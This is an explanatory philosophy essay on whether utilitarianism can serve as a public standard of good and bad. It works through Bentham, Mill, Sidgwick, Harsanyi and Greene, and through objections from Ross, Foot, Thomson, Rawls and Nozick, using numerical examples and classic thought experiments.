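# Utilitarianism as a Public Standard of Good and Bad, and How Widely It Is Accepted

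## What would it mean to use utilitarianism as a public standard?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Well-being here means how well a person's life goes for that person; philosophers and economists also call it welfare or utility. A public standard is a test of good and bad that people openly use to judge and justify conduct and policy to one another. A true moral theory could make a poor public standard because people misapply it or distrust anyone who uses it, and a false one might still work tolerably well for a finance ministry.

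The classical utilitarians were reformers of law and government as well as moralists. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham applied his principle of utility to "every measure of government" as well as to private acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*, he used this principle to argue for votes for women, prison reform and the abolition of slavery. John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) campaigned in Parliament for a wider franchise. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) helped organise the Cambridge lectures for women that led to the founding of Newnham College in 1871.

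### Three claims and an example

Utilitarianism combines several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classical version into eleven claims, but three matter most.

Utilitarianism combines three claims. The first, consequentialism, is that acts are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their results are. If breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong only because of the harm that follows. The second, welfarism, is that only well-being makes results good, so freedom, knowledge or an old forest matters only so far as it makes some life go better. The third, summing, is that the value of a result is the total of everyone's well-being, with equal amounts counting equally no matter whose they are. "Everyone" includes more than fellow citizens. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, counted future people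 as well as living ones and, like Bentham and Mill, any animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. The classical writers said it was pleasure and freedom from pain. Some later utilitarians say it is the satisfaction of desires, and others say it is a list of goods such as friendship and achievement. These accounts probably agree on most public decisions, since illness, poverty and fear count as bad on all of them.

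Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect only three people. Under the first, each person has a well-being of 6. Under the second, two people have 9 and the third has 2. The totals are 18 and 20, so a utilitarian prefers the second. The third person's loss of 4 counts in full, but it is smaller than the other two people's combined gain of 6.

Utilitarianism ranks policies by total well-being, not by how many people gain. Suppose one policy gives each of three people 6 units of well-being, and another gives them 7, 7 and 2. Two of the three would be better off under the second policy, but a utilitarian would choose the first because its total is 18 rather than 16. The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" blurs this point, and Bentham, who had helped to make it popular, later backed away from it.

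Someone who thinks 6, 6, 6 is the right choice has to reject at least one of the three claims or doubt the numbers. A critic of consequentialism can grant that 9, 9, 2 is the better result and still object to how the government would reach it. Perhaps the government had promised the third person that her pension was safe, and the unequal policy takes money from it. Her score of 2 already includes her distress, but this critic counts the broken promise as a further wrong.

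A critic of welfarism would ask what else changed. If the extra points came from felling an ancient forest that none of the three ever visits, for example, a welfarist would see no loss unless some person or animal was worse off for it, and many people disagree with that view.

A critic of summing objects to the arithmetic. There are other ways to combine the same scores:

| Way of combining the scores | 6, 6, 6 | 9, 9, 2 | Better policy |
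|---|---|---|---|
| Add them (utilitarianism) | 18 | 20 | 9, 9, 2 |
| Add their square roots | 7.35 | 7.41 | 9, 9, 2 |
| Multiply them | 216 | 162 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Look only at the worst-off person | 6 | 2 | 6, 6, 6 |

Taking square roots and multiplying both give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is, an idea philosophers call prioritarianism. A person can therefore give extra weight to the worst off and still agree with the utilitarian here, depending on how much extra weight they give. Critics of plain addition object that it gives no extra weight to the worst off. Sen (1979) argues in *Equality of What?* that it lets even the minutest gain in the total outweigh the most blatant inequality. Sidgwick did use equality, but only to break ties. His principle favours 6, 6, 6 over 9, 7, 2, which both total 18, but it does not favour equal shares when the choice is between totals of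 18 and 20.

Authors disagree about whether this complaint is compatible with welfarism. By Sen's definition, a person who objects to the unequal spread can still be a welfarist, since she considers only the three scores. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Chappell co-wrote, treats placing any value on equal shares as a departure from welfarism. Sen's usage is more convenient because it separates disputes about how to share from disputes about what is worth sharing.

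The scores measure well-being rather than money. Utilitarians usually favour a more equal distribution of money, because an extra thousand pounds tends to do more for a poor person than for a rich one. If everyone turned income into well-being at exactly the same diminishing rate, dividing a fixed sum equally would produce the greatest total well-being. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity" and offers a case where maximising the total leads to inequality instead. One of two people, who has a disability, gets half as much well-being as the other from any given income. If well-being rises with the square root of income, the total is greatest when the other person has four times as much money, so the disabled person has less money and also gets less well-being from a given amount. Sen did not claim that disability generally works this way. A disabled person may well gain more than others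 from extra income, in which case a utilitarian would give them more, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

Using utilitarianism as a public standard also assumes that one person's well-being can be compared with another's on a single scale. Sidgwick acknowledged that without this assumption, the idea of a greatest total would be a mathematical absurdity. Philosophers have proposed many methods of comparison but agree on none. Sidgwick accepted that the sums would be rough, but thought they should still be as accurate as possible.

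### Outcomes, acts, rules and decisions

A person can accept that 9, 9, 2 is a better outcome than 6, 6, 6 without accepting that the government acts wrongly if it chooses 6, 6, 6. The first claim is about which outcomes are good or bad, and the second is about whether an act is right or wrong. An official report, for example, might set out how much good each option would do and leave open whether the government may choose it.

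Since nobody knows the results in advance, the practical version of the test uses expected results: the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then added up. *Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50 per cent chance of saving 150. The first option saves 100 lives on average and the second saves 75, so the first is better by this test.

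Utilitarians also disagree about what to judge by its results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains that they can judge laws, policies, character traits and moral codes as well as single acts. William Paley, an eighteenth-century Anglican writer, raised the case of a man who could serve the public better in Parliament than out of it and could win a seat by bribery. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own results, so they would call the bribe right if it would do more good than anything else the man could do, counting all the damage to elections and trust. Rule utilitarians judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. They would call the bribe wrong even on the rare occasion when it would do good, because general acceptance of bribery by well-meaning candidates would be a disaster. Paley gave an early version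 of the rule-utilitarian answer.

Utilitarianism can be used as a criterion of what makes an act right or as a decision procedure, the method a person should use in deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who meets the criterion without calculating to a golfer, whose ball obeys the laws of physics although he calculates no forces before he swings. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculation before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick held that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end people consciously aim at. Chappell and his co-authors know of nobody who has ever defended the theory as both criterion and everyday method. An act utilitarian can therefore refuse bribes out of habit. She still differs from a rule utilitarian because she thinks breaking the habit would be right whenever the results really were better.

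Utilitarians can answer the charge that they would spend their lives calculating by saying that people are better off not consulting the utilitarian criterion. But then it is unclear in what sense people use it as a public standard. One answer is that they consult it together occasionally, when they revise the rules they otherwise follow without calculation. Sidgwick considered a less comfortable answer, that an enlightened few might know the criterion and keep it from everyone else.

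### The rival views

Deontology is the family of views on which an act can be wrong even if it has the best results, or required even if it doesn't. A deontologist might hold that the government must not raid the promised pension, whether doing so would raise total well-being by two points or by twenty. Most deontologists also care about results, and use them to choose among the acts that duty permits.

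Virtue ethics starts from character. Its defenders ask what an honest, just or generous person would do, and see good conduct as the expression of such traits. A virtue ethicist comparing the two policies would ask what kind of legislator could leave one citizen at 2 to lift two others from 6 to 9, and with what attitude.

Common-sense morality is the mix of rules, rights, loyalties and concern for results that most people use without a theory. Parents may favour their own children, people should keep their promises, and a bad enough emergency can excuse a lie. Sidgwick called it the "Morality of Common Sense". It has no official ranking of its parts, so two people who rely on it can disagree about a case and have no agreed way to settle it. Any new public standard would have to replace it, correct it or coexist with it.

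### What "public standard" and "accepted" can mean

A society could use utilitarianism publicly in at least three ways, and a person could consistently want one of them without the others.

Officials might apply utilitarianism when they choose among laws, budgets or medical treatments. Bentham had this use in mind, though he did not want the law to enforce every beneficial act. His chapter *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence* says that private ethics and legislation have the same end, happiness, but that the legislator should hold back wherever punishment would be groundless, ineffective or needless, or would do more harm than it prevented. In the case of drunkenness, he argued that the state could gather the evidence only by "spreading dismay through every family", and that enforcement would do far more harm than the drinking. A government may thus have utilitarian reasons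 to leave people alone. The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks the theory suits officials better than it suits private individuals.

Citizens might appeal to utilitarianism openly in argument. Two neighbours who disagree about a speed limit are doing something like this if both accept that the question is how to weigh deaths and injuries against everyone's lost time. Bentham thought public argument needed such a test. He wrote that a man who judges by his own feeling of approval must either impose that feeling on everyone else, which is despotism, or let everyone else judge by their own feelings, which leaves nothing more to argue about. This is a good argument against relying on feeling alone, but it has much less force against other standards that people can share and reason about, such as a list of rights.

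Parents and schools might also teach utilitarianism to everyone as the code to live by. This is the most ambitious use, and a utilitarian could well oppose it. If children who learn to keep their promises grow up to do more good than children who learn to calculate which act does the most good, a utilitarian should want children to be taught to keep promises. A country could then run its ministries on utilitarian lines while teaching its children ordinary moral rules.

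"Accepted" is also ambiguous. To accept utilitarianism can mean to endorse the theory, or to give the answers a utilitarian would give in particular cases. Bentham thought that most people embrace the principle on most occasions without thinking of it, but that not many, even among the most intelligent, embrace it "purely and without reserve".

A person's answer to a single case does not settle whether they are a utilitarian. Someone who votes for 9, 9, 2 may be adding up well-being, but may instead believe that the majority should get its way, or be a prioritarian of the mild square-root kind. If these three voters then choose between 7, 7, 2 and 6, 6, 6, the believer in majorities picks 7, 7, 2 and the other two pick 6, 6, 6. One case can show that a person's answer matches the utilitarian one, but it takes several well-chosen cases to show why. A convinced utilitarian may also refuse to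 endorse a harmful act in a survey question because she does not believe that such acts ever turn out as well as the question stipulates.

*Introduction to Utilitarianism*, another chapter of the online textbook, points out that in ordinary speech the word "utilitarian" suggests joyless functionality or even selfishness. People asked outright whether they are utilitarians could therefore reject the label while accepting most of the theory.

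## Why think that judging by consequences is already common sense?

The best-known arguments for utilitarianism start from things most people already do or believe. People complain about harm, make exceptions to rules when following them would do damage, and tell their children to imagine being in someone else's place. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, and more recently the economist John Harsanyi and the psychologist Joshua Greene, each argued for the theory from habits like these.

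### Something outside the speaker to argue about

In *Of Principles Adverse to That of Utility*, the second chapter of his 1789 book, Bentham went through the phrases moralists of his day used to support their judgements: the moral sense, common sense, the law of nature, the fitness of things. He thought each only restated the speaker's approval or disapproval, and he called them "contrivances for avoiding the obligation of appealing to any external standard".

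For Bentham, an external standard is a consideration that both sides can examine, whatever either of them feels. One of his examples is King James I of England, who burned two men for their religious opinions and wrote a furious book against tobacco. Bentham supposed that the king would have burned smokers too if public opinion had let him. A ruler with only his dislikes to go on has to "punish as you hate", and evidence about disease cannot correct a dislike of smoking. If the test is harm, a subject can ask whom the smoker hurts and how badly, and that evidence can change the answer.

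In a long note to the chapter, Bentham separated three questions: where moral feelings come from, whether a person thinking alone can justify them without appealing to utility, and whether a person "addressing himself to the community" can do so. He thought the first two mattered comparatively little, so his argument is mainly about what counts as a reason in public.

Bentham also thought that popular feeling already leaned towards utility. People tend to hate what hurts them, so they mostly condemn harmful acts, and he thought this was why the criminal courts worked tolerably well. But people misjudge an act when its harm is hard to trace. A man may suffer under a new tax without realising that the government needed it because his neighbour had dodged the old one.

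In *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833), Mill wrote that Bentham's approach to his opponents was "not fair treatment of the believers in other moral principles", since ignorant people misuse every way of speaking. Bentham's argument also has a problem, because facts about harm can settle a dispute only between people who already agree that harm is what counts. Someone who thinks blasphemy is wrong even when it hurts nobody will not be persuaded by such facts, and may reply that Bentham's preference for happiness is just another feeling of approval. Bentham's chapter opens by saying that if utility is the right principle, any principle that departs from it must be wrong, which doesn't help a reader who doubts that utility is the right principle. Even so, nearly everyone recognises harm as a reason, unlike one man's dislike.

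### An umpire for rules that conflict

Critics told Mill that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect general happiness before doing it. He answered that people have had all of human history to learn which kinds of act do harm, and that ordinary rules, such as those against theft or lying, are based on what they have learned. He called these rules secondary principles. Just as sailors go to sea with the astronomical tables already worked out, people go through life with their minds made up on most questions of right and wrong. They need to consult the principle of utility directly only when two secondary principles conflict.

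One of Mill's examples is a cooperative that has to decide whether to pay skilled workers more. Some members say that anyone who does their best deserves the same pay, and that talented people already have enough advantages. Others say that skilled workers produce more of what the cooperative sells, so equal pay robs them. Mill thought both sides were appealing to real principles of justice, so justice alone couldn't settle the dispute. He thought the only way to decide was to ask which arrangement would do society the most good.

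Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, doubt that a rational person needs an umpire between her values. She may hold several values that have no common measure, and they think it begs a large question to assume that she must judge all her decisions by one criterion. A woman who has promised to help a colleague on the day her child falls ill usually decides what to do without such a criterion. Sen and Williams find the demand for general rules more plausible in public life, because the government of a large and open society has to explain its decisions in terms that strangers can follow. Mill's argument therefore works better as a defense of a public standard than as a description of private conscience.

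Even in public life, a standard used only to settle conflicts between principles has a limited role. The members of the cooperative could use the general good to choose between two principles of pay and still refuse to break a signed contract for its sake when no other principle is at stake. Mill would have said that contracts get their authority from the general good. To defend that claim, he needed evidence about why people hold the rules they do, and Sidgwick collected much more of it than Mill had.

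### Sidgwick on promises

Sidgwick examined the rules of common-sense morality one at a time, looking for any that were precise and certain enough to stand alone. Promise-keeping seemed to him the strongest candidate, since it is simpler and more definite than most rules. But when he set out what people clearly agree on, he found that they treat a promise as binding only under several conditions. The table lists the circumstances that, on his account, release the promiser or at least put the duty in doubt. The reasons beside them are ones a person might give to defend each exception, based on its results or on the idea that a promise binds because someone freely agreed to it.

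| What puts the promise in doubt | A reason from results | A reason from consent |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides understood it differently | There was no shared expectation to disappoint | The promiser never agreed to that |
| The other person gives a release | Nobody is let down | The claim was theirs to give up |
| Force or fraud produced it | Keeping it would reward threats and lies | The agreement was not free |
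| It conflicts with an earlier obligation | Keeping it would let someone else down | The promiser was not free to offer it |
| Keeping it would harm the person who received it | The harm defeats the purpose | None obvious |
| Keeping it would cost the promiser far too much | The cost exceeds the benefit | None obvious |
| Circumstances have changed a great deal | The expected benefit may have gone | Both sides assumed things would stay the same |

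Sidgwick's argument starts from this vagueness. He reports that some people think a promise binds whatever happens, while others think a large enough change in circumstances removes the obligation. Common sense has no agreed answer here, or when two duties conflict. In such cases, people tend to argue about effects. Sidgwick observes that even someone who holds that a rule is self-evident will usually defend their own reading of it by pointing out how useful it is.

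Sidgwick found the same pattern in the weight people give to different virtues. They expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat than from a friend. He also found it in differences between societies. He cites the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart, who noted that people commonly condemn lending at interest where commerce is undeveloped, because lenders there usually profit from a neighbour's desperate need. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but Sidgwick relied on there being so many, covering the rules, their exceptions, their relative importance and their variation from place to place.

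He did not think that people had consciously worked out their moral rules from the benefits, and he found the connection harder to see the further back he looked. He called utilitarianism "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality". He also did not want common morality to match utilitarianism perfectly, since adopting the theory would then make no practical difference.

The case of promises supports him up to a point. Reasons from results cover every row of the table, while reasons from consent cover only five of the seven. But someone who cares about both consent and results can also explain every row, as well as a judgement that utilitarians have some trouble explaining. As Sidgwick notes, people ordinarily think they should keep promises to the dead, whom a broken promise can no longer injure. A utilitarian can answer that the living are happier knowing that others will respect their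 wishes after they die. That is a good reason to have the practice, but it doesn't explain why a secret breach, which would disturb nobody's confidence, still seems wrong.

The vagueness of ordinary rules is also less of a defect if people do not mean them as absolute commands. Hooker, in *Sidgwick and Commonsense Morality*, argues that common-sense principles are more appealing as statements of *pro tanto* considerations, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed by others. On that reading, "keep your promises" needs no list of exceptions, and a conflict between two duties just means that there are reasons on both sides.

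Scholars disagree about how much weight Sidgwick put on the fit with common sense. According to *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton, 2010), the political philosopher John Rawls thought the fit was Sidgwick's whole justification for the theory, while Peter Singer, a utilitarian, thought Sidgwick rested the theory on self-evident principles. If Singer is right, Sidgwick could lose some of the argument about promises without undermining his justification.

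### How much would the match prove?

Two essays in Miller and Williams (1982), *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, test the argument from common sense. Allan Gibbard's "Inchoately Utilitarian Common Sense" takes its title from Sidgwick's description of ordinary morality and begins with Sidgwick's comparison of that morality to skilled crafts. Gibbard imagines artisans who revere the maxims of their trade without knowing why the maxims are useful. If a maxim keeps leading to spoiled work, they gradually lose respect for it and adopt another. Moral rules might develop in the same way, so that people value promises for their own sake but would stop respecting any kind of promise that regularly led to misery.

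Gibbard did not say that this account was true, but he asked whether it would give anyone a reason to be a utilitarian if it were. He answered that it might, but that the reason would favour rule utilitarianism. The process he describes selects rules that do good when a whole society respects them, rather than the best act on each occasion. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued against utilitarianism using cases in which breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it. People who had grown up with well-adapted rules would judge the breach wrong, as Ross did, even though an act utilitarian would call it right. An act utilitarian might reply that this judgement is a by-product of a habit of following rules, and that people would abandon it if they thought hard enough, but Gibbard left open whether they would.

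Showing that a morality is correct takes more than explaining where it came from. Gibbard reasoned that moral judgements deserve most trust when people form them in good conditions, free of distortions such as customs that are no longer useful. If people's judgements in those conditions matched the most beneficial rules for their society, anyone who trusted considered moral judgement at all would have a reason to accept rule utilitarianism.

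It is hard to decide what counts as a distortion. Gibbard suggested that powerful people have more influence on a society's morality, so its rules may favour their happiness over everyone else's. Hardly anyone would defend that bias once they noticed it. He also suggested that small bands of hunter-gatherers avoided fights by agreeing on what each person was due, and that this left humans with a strong sense of fair shares that does not correspond to total happiness. A utilitarian might call that sense a distortion too, but a critic could call it the part of morality that utilitarians have missed. Gibbard admitted that he was puzzled about what to conclude.

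A. John Simmons replied that Sidgwick had shown only that ordinary rules are useful, when he needed to show that people are aiming at the greatest possible happiness. Simmons imagined strict prohibitions that come from a belief in human dignity and do considerable good, though never as much as looser rules would. People might keep these prohibitions for centuries while dropping other rules that became harmful, and the historical record would look just as Sidgwick described it. Simmons thought the natural conclusion would be that common sense treats happiness as one good end among others. In his introduction to the volume, William Williams argued similarly that even if eating salt promotes health, it doesn't follow that people like salt because they care about their health.

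Simmons has the stronger argument in this exchange. The evidence from common sense shows that people give a lot of weight to results, but it fits a mixed morality at least as well as a utilitarian one.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi starts from the idea behind the golden rule, rather than from the history of morality. The idea is that a moral judgement should not depend on who the judge is. His essay in Sen and Williams's collection gives the example of a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is doing well out of it. Nobody would call that a moral judgement, but it would start to look like one if he chose between capitalism and socialism without knowing what position he would have in either.

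Harsanyi made this precise. Suppose that a society has *n* people, and that under some policy their utilities are U₁, U₂, and so on up to Uₙ. An impartial chooser imagines having the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of them, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. According to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, she should pick the policy with the highest expected utility. Since every chance is 1/*n*, that expected utility is:

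W = (1/*n*)U₁ + (1/*n*)U₂ + … + (1/*n*)Uₙ = (1/*n*) ΣUᵢ

This is the average utility of the society. When the population is fixed, *n* is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average also has the highest total. In the earlier example, the chooser's expected utility is 6 under the policy that gives 6, 6, 6 and about 6.67 under the one that gives 9, 9, 2, so she chooses the second. When a policy changes the number of people, the policy with the highest average may not have the highest total. Adding a fourth person with a utility of 4 to the group at 6, 6, 6 raises the total from 18 to 22 but lowers the average from 6 to 5.5. Harsanyi preferred the average in such cases.

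Rawls used a very similar thought experiment to argue against utilitarianism. His choosers do not know their place in society either, but they assign no probabilities and choose the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best, which here is 6, 6, 6. Harsanyi thought this was irrational. In an earlier paper he pointed out that a person who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. Rawls defended such caution only for a single choice about society's basic institutions, when people have no basis for estimating probabilities and much to lose.

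Harsanyi gave a second proof that doesn't use the imagined chooser. He assumed that each person's preferences, and the moral judge's, obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk. He also assumed that if at least one person prefers policy A to policy B and nobody prefers B, the judge must prefer A. It follows that the judge ranks policies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights. If the judge must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

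In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption about the judge. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ann and Bob, who would benefit equally. It can give the dose to Ann or toss a coin. The expected total benefit is the same either way, so Harsanyi's judge has to be indifferent. The imagined chooser, who is equally likely to be Ann or Bob, is indifferent too, because she has a half chance of getting the dose either way. Yet most people would say the coin toss is fairer, because it gives Bob a chance.

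Harsanyi replied that chance had already decided who would be born as Ann and who as Bob, so a second lottery adds nothing. Bob is unlikely to accept this, and a better reply is that the outcomes differ in ways the example leaves out. If Bob resents the hospital's choice, or if doctors who are free to choose end up favouring their friends, a utilitarian can count these as losses and recommend tossing a coin. But a utilitarian has to reject the objection that passing Bob over is unfair even when nobody is any worse off for it. Diamond's critics could also describe unfairness as a bad feature of the outcome, which would keep the mathematics but give up the idea that only well-being makes outcomes good.

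Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark developed it in 1991. Harsanyi derives utilities from people's choices among gambles, and these utilities need not measure well-being. Suppose a cautious person is indifferent between a life with a well-being of 6 for certain and an even chance of 4 or 9, although the gamble averages 6.5. Harsanyi's method would then place the utility of 6 exactly halfway between the utilities of 4 and 9. The logarithms of the well-being scores have this property, and adding logarithms ranks policies in the same way as multiplying the scores. If everyone were cautious in this way, Harsanyi's chooser would prefer scores of 6, 6, 6 to 9, 9, 2, because their product is larger. She would still be adding up utilities in his sense, but she would not be maximising total well-being.

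Harsanyi answered that choices under risk show how much people care about what they could gain or lose. He describes a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The man must care at least a thousand times as much about winning as about losing the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. This is a sensible reading of many gambles, but two people could care equally about the prizes and differ only in how they feel about risk. The philosopher John Broome suggested a deeper reply, that amounts of well-being may have no clear meaning apart from how they weigh against one another in such choices. If so, Sen and Weymark's contrast between utility and well-being is much weaker. But a defender who gives this reply can no longer appeal to an independent measure of how well people's lives go, and many people think they understand such a measure perfectly well.

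Harsanyi's argument is therefore strong for people who accept that the moral judge should treat chances as a rational gambler does, that choices under risk measure well-being, and that one person's well-being can be compared with another's. Common sense supports the impartiality he began with, but it doesn't settle the first two assumptions, and in everyday life people compare well-being only roughly.

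### A common currency

Greene's *Moral Tribes* (2013) begins with disagreement between moralities. He imagines several tribes of herders, each with its own way of sharing land and animals. People cooperate well within each tribe because their moral feelings restrain selfishness. When the tribes move to the same new pasture, they fight because each thinks its own arrangements are common sense. Greene thinks that modern disputes, such as those over taxes and abortion, often have this form, and that the feelings that hold each group together make the disputes worse.

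He proposes that groups settle such disputes in a common currency, the quality of people's experience. Members of every tribe care about their own happiness and suffering and those of people close to them. They can also see that, from a neutral point of view, no tribe's happiness counts for more than another's. Put together, these two ideas give something close to utilitarianism. Greene does not claim that it is any tribe's native morality. He recommends it as a second language for arguments between groups, and leaves everyday life within a group mostly to moral feeling. (He also has a psychological argument for distrusting many of the feelings that oppose utilitarianism, but the proposal can stand without it.)

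The main objection is that happiness, the supposed common measure, is one party's own standard. For example, a town may have to decide whether shops can open on Sundays. One group thinks that God set the day aside for rest, and another thinks that shopkeepers may do as they like with their own property. A utilitarian official would add up wages, convenience, family time and the distress of believers. This would count the first group's main claim, that Sunday trading is a sin, only as distress, and the second group's claim to a right only as frustration or lost income. Both groups care about happiness, but neither has agreed that it should measure everything else they care about.

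Greene can reply that the town has to decide somehow, and that any other standard would be even more partisan. All sides can at least discuss effects on people's lives, which is a good reason to start with them and may be enough in many disputes. But the groups could also use a vote, a compromise or a rule that leaves each household free to choose, and they might accept one of these more readily than a calculation that treats their deepest convictions as preferences. A utilitarian could endorse any of these methods for its good effects, but the groups need not accept it for that reason.

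### "Results matter" and "only results matter"

Almost everyone accepts that results matter. Rawls, a firm critic of utilitarianism, wrote that a moral doctrine that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". Utilitarians need the much stronger claim that only results matter, and that they should be judged by total well-being. Sidgwick recognized this difference, separating the claim that virtue always produces happiness from the claim that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness.

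A person can also hold a view between the two. Sidgwick thought that ordinary moral reasoning was most often "a loose combination or confusion of methods". A person might judge most policies by their results, use results to settle conflicts between duties, and still think that a promise or a right counts for something apart from the good it does. Sen and Williams describe a similar middle position about well-being, in which a thing has value only if somebody wants or enjoys it, but its value is not proportional to how much they do.

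Everyday cases rarely show which of these views a person holds. Suppose a finance minister could raise total well-being by cutting a pension that the government had promised. A utilitarian would make the cut for any net gain, however small. Someone with a mixed view would require a large gain, because she thinks the promise matters in itself. Both would break the promise to prevent a famine, and both would keep it in the usual case, where breaking it damages trust and does more harm than good. They disagree only when breaking it would bring a modest gain even after every bad effect is counted. To establish the strong claim, a utilitarian has to show that the person with the mixed view is wrong to be reluctant in that case.

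## Does it allow some people to be wronged for the benefit of others?

W. D. Ross defended the person who hesitates to break a promise for a modest gain, and he built much of his case against utilitarianism on that situation. Later critics used harsher examples, in which one person dies so that several can live. In each case total well-being goes up, yet somebody seems to have a legitimate complaint.

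### A promise that would do slightly less good

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, supposes that he can keep a promise to one person, producing 1,000 units of good for her, or break it and produce 1,001 units for someone to whom he has promised nothing. The other consequences are equally good either way. His argument is short:

1. If only results make acts right or wrong, a gain of one unit is enough to justify breaking the promise.
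2. A gain of one unit is not enough.
3. So the promise itself, and not only its results, helps to determine what he should do.

This is an objection to consequentialism, whether or not one accepts welfarism or summing. Ross raised it against G. E. Moore, who thought that knowledge, as well as pleasure, was good in itself, so including goods such as knowledge in the total does not answer it.

Ross held that a promise creates a "prima facie duty", which a weightier duty can override. His other prima facie duties include making up for past wrongs, returning favours, doing good and not injuring people, which he considered more binding than doing good. He would miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident because he considered relieving distress the weightier duty, not because it would produce more good in total.

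Utilitarians reply that the example leaves out trust. Suppose keeping the promise does 20 units of good by strengthening people's confidence in promises, and breaking it does 30 units of harm by weakening that confidence. The scores are then 1,020 for keeping it and 971 for breaking it. Ross answered by raising the benefit. If breaking the promise would do 1,051 units of immediate good, its net score is 1,021, and the utilitarian must again break it for one extra unit of good. Ross also imagined two men dying together, alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nothing the promiser does can affect general confidence, but Ross thought he still had a duty to keep his word.

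Orsi (2012), in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, describes another reply, which is to count breaking a promise as bad in itself and subtract that badness from the total. Keeping the promise then gives the better result, but well-being is no longer the only thing that makes results good. J. J. C. Smart, who defends act utilitarianism in the first half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), refused to count "having just kept a promise" as a good result. If he had, anyone who thinks promises are binding would have qualified as a utilitarian.

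### An innocent man and a riot

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a small-town sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) accepts that good results matter in choosing punishments, but holds that officials must first settle whether a punishment is just.

His argument needs the premises that a utilitarian must judge a punishment by its effects alone, and that punishing a man for something he did not do is wrong even when the effects are good. This is another objection to consequentialism, and it depends on a fact about the past, namely whether the man did what he is being punished for. A utilitarian can take account of his innocence only through its effects, such as the real culprit remaining free.

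Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, asked whether such a case is horrifying because it involves corrupting the courts. She changed the story so that a private person kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal, and she still found it horrifying.

### A healthy visitor and five patients

Foot also asked why doctors may not kill a person for "spare parts". *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the standard version. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked thought it would be wrong for the surgeon to take them anyway.

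If only results mattered, the surgeon should operate, because one death is better than five. If he should not, then it also matters how the deaths come about. Foot still thought that numbers count in some cases. She thought that a doctor with a scarce drug should save five patients who each need a fifth of it rather than one who needs it all, and that the driver of a runaway tram should steer towards one workman rather than five. She explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. The doctor chooses whom to help and the driver chooses whom to injure, but the surgeon would have to injure one person to help others.

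Thomson then described a bystander who can throw a switch to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. If he does nothing, he merely lets the five die, so on Foot's account he apparently may not kill the one to save them. Thomson thought he was allowed to. (Psychologists have since used such cases in surveys.) *Thomson's Trolley Problem* says that no solution is uncontroversial and that Thomson later decided she had been wrong to reject Foot's. A deontologist can be sure that the surgeon must not operate and still not know which principle forbids it, but anyone writing a code of conduct for officials would need a principle.

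### Separate lives

A person who has a painful operation to improve their later health accepts a loss for a larger gain. In the 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to extend this reasoning to a whole society. On this approach, an imagined impartial spectator feels everyone's desires as his own and balances them as one person balances the present against the future. Rawls objects that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

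This objection is to adding up well-being across different people. Someone who accepts a loss for a gain in their own life receives that gain, but when the gain goes to others, the loser may get nothing back. A rule that is rational for one person therefore needs further argument before it applies to a society. If a government chooses well-being levels of 9, 9 and 2 over 6, 6 and 6, the third person loses 4 points while the other two gain 3 each. Sen and Williams compare the people in a utilitarian sum to petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption.

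The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick drew a stronger conclusion. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2022) quotes him as writing that there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives", and no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good. He therefore treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he thought these rights existed before any government and bound governments too.

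Elizabeth Anscombe questioned whether the number of people helped matters, even in cases where nobody injures anyone. Replying to Foot, she argued that a doctor could give all of the scarce drug to the one patient who needed it all. She said that none of the other five could claim the doctor owed it to him, and asked whom the doctor had wronged.

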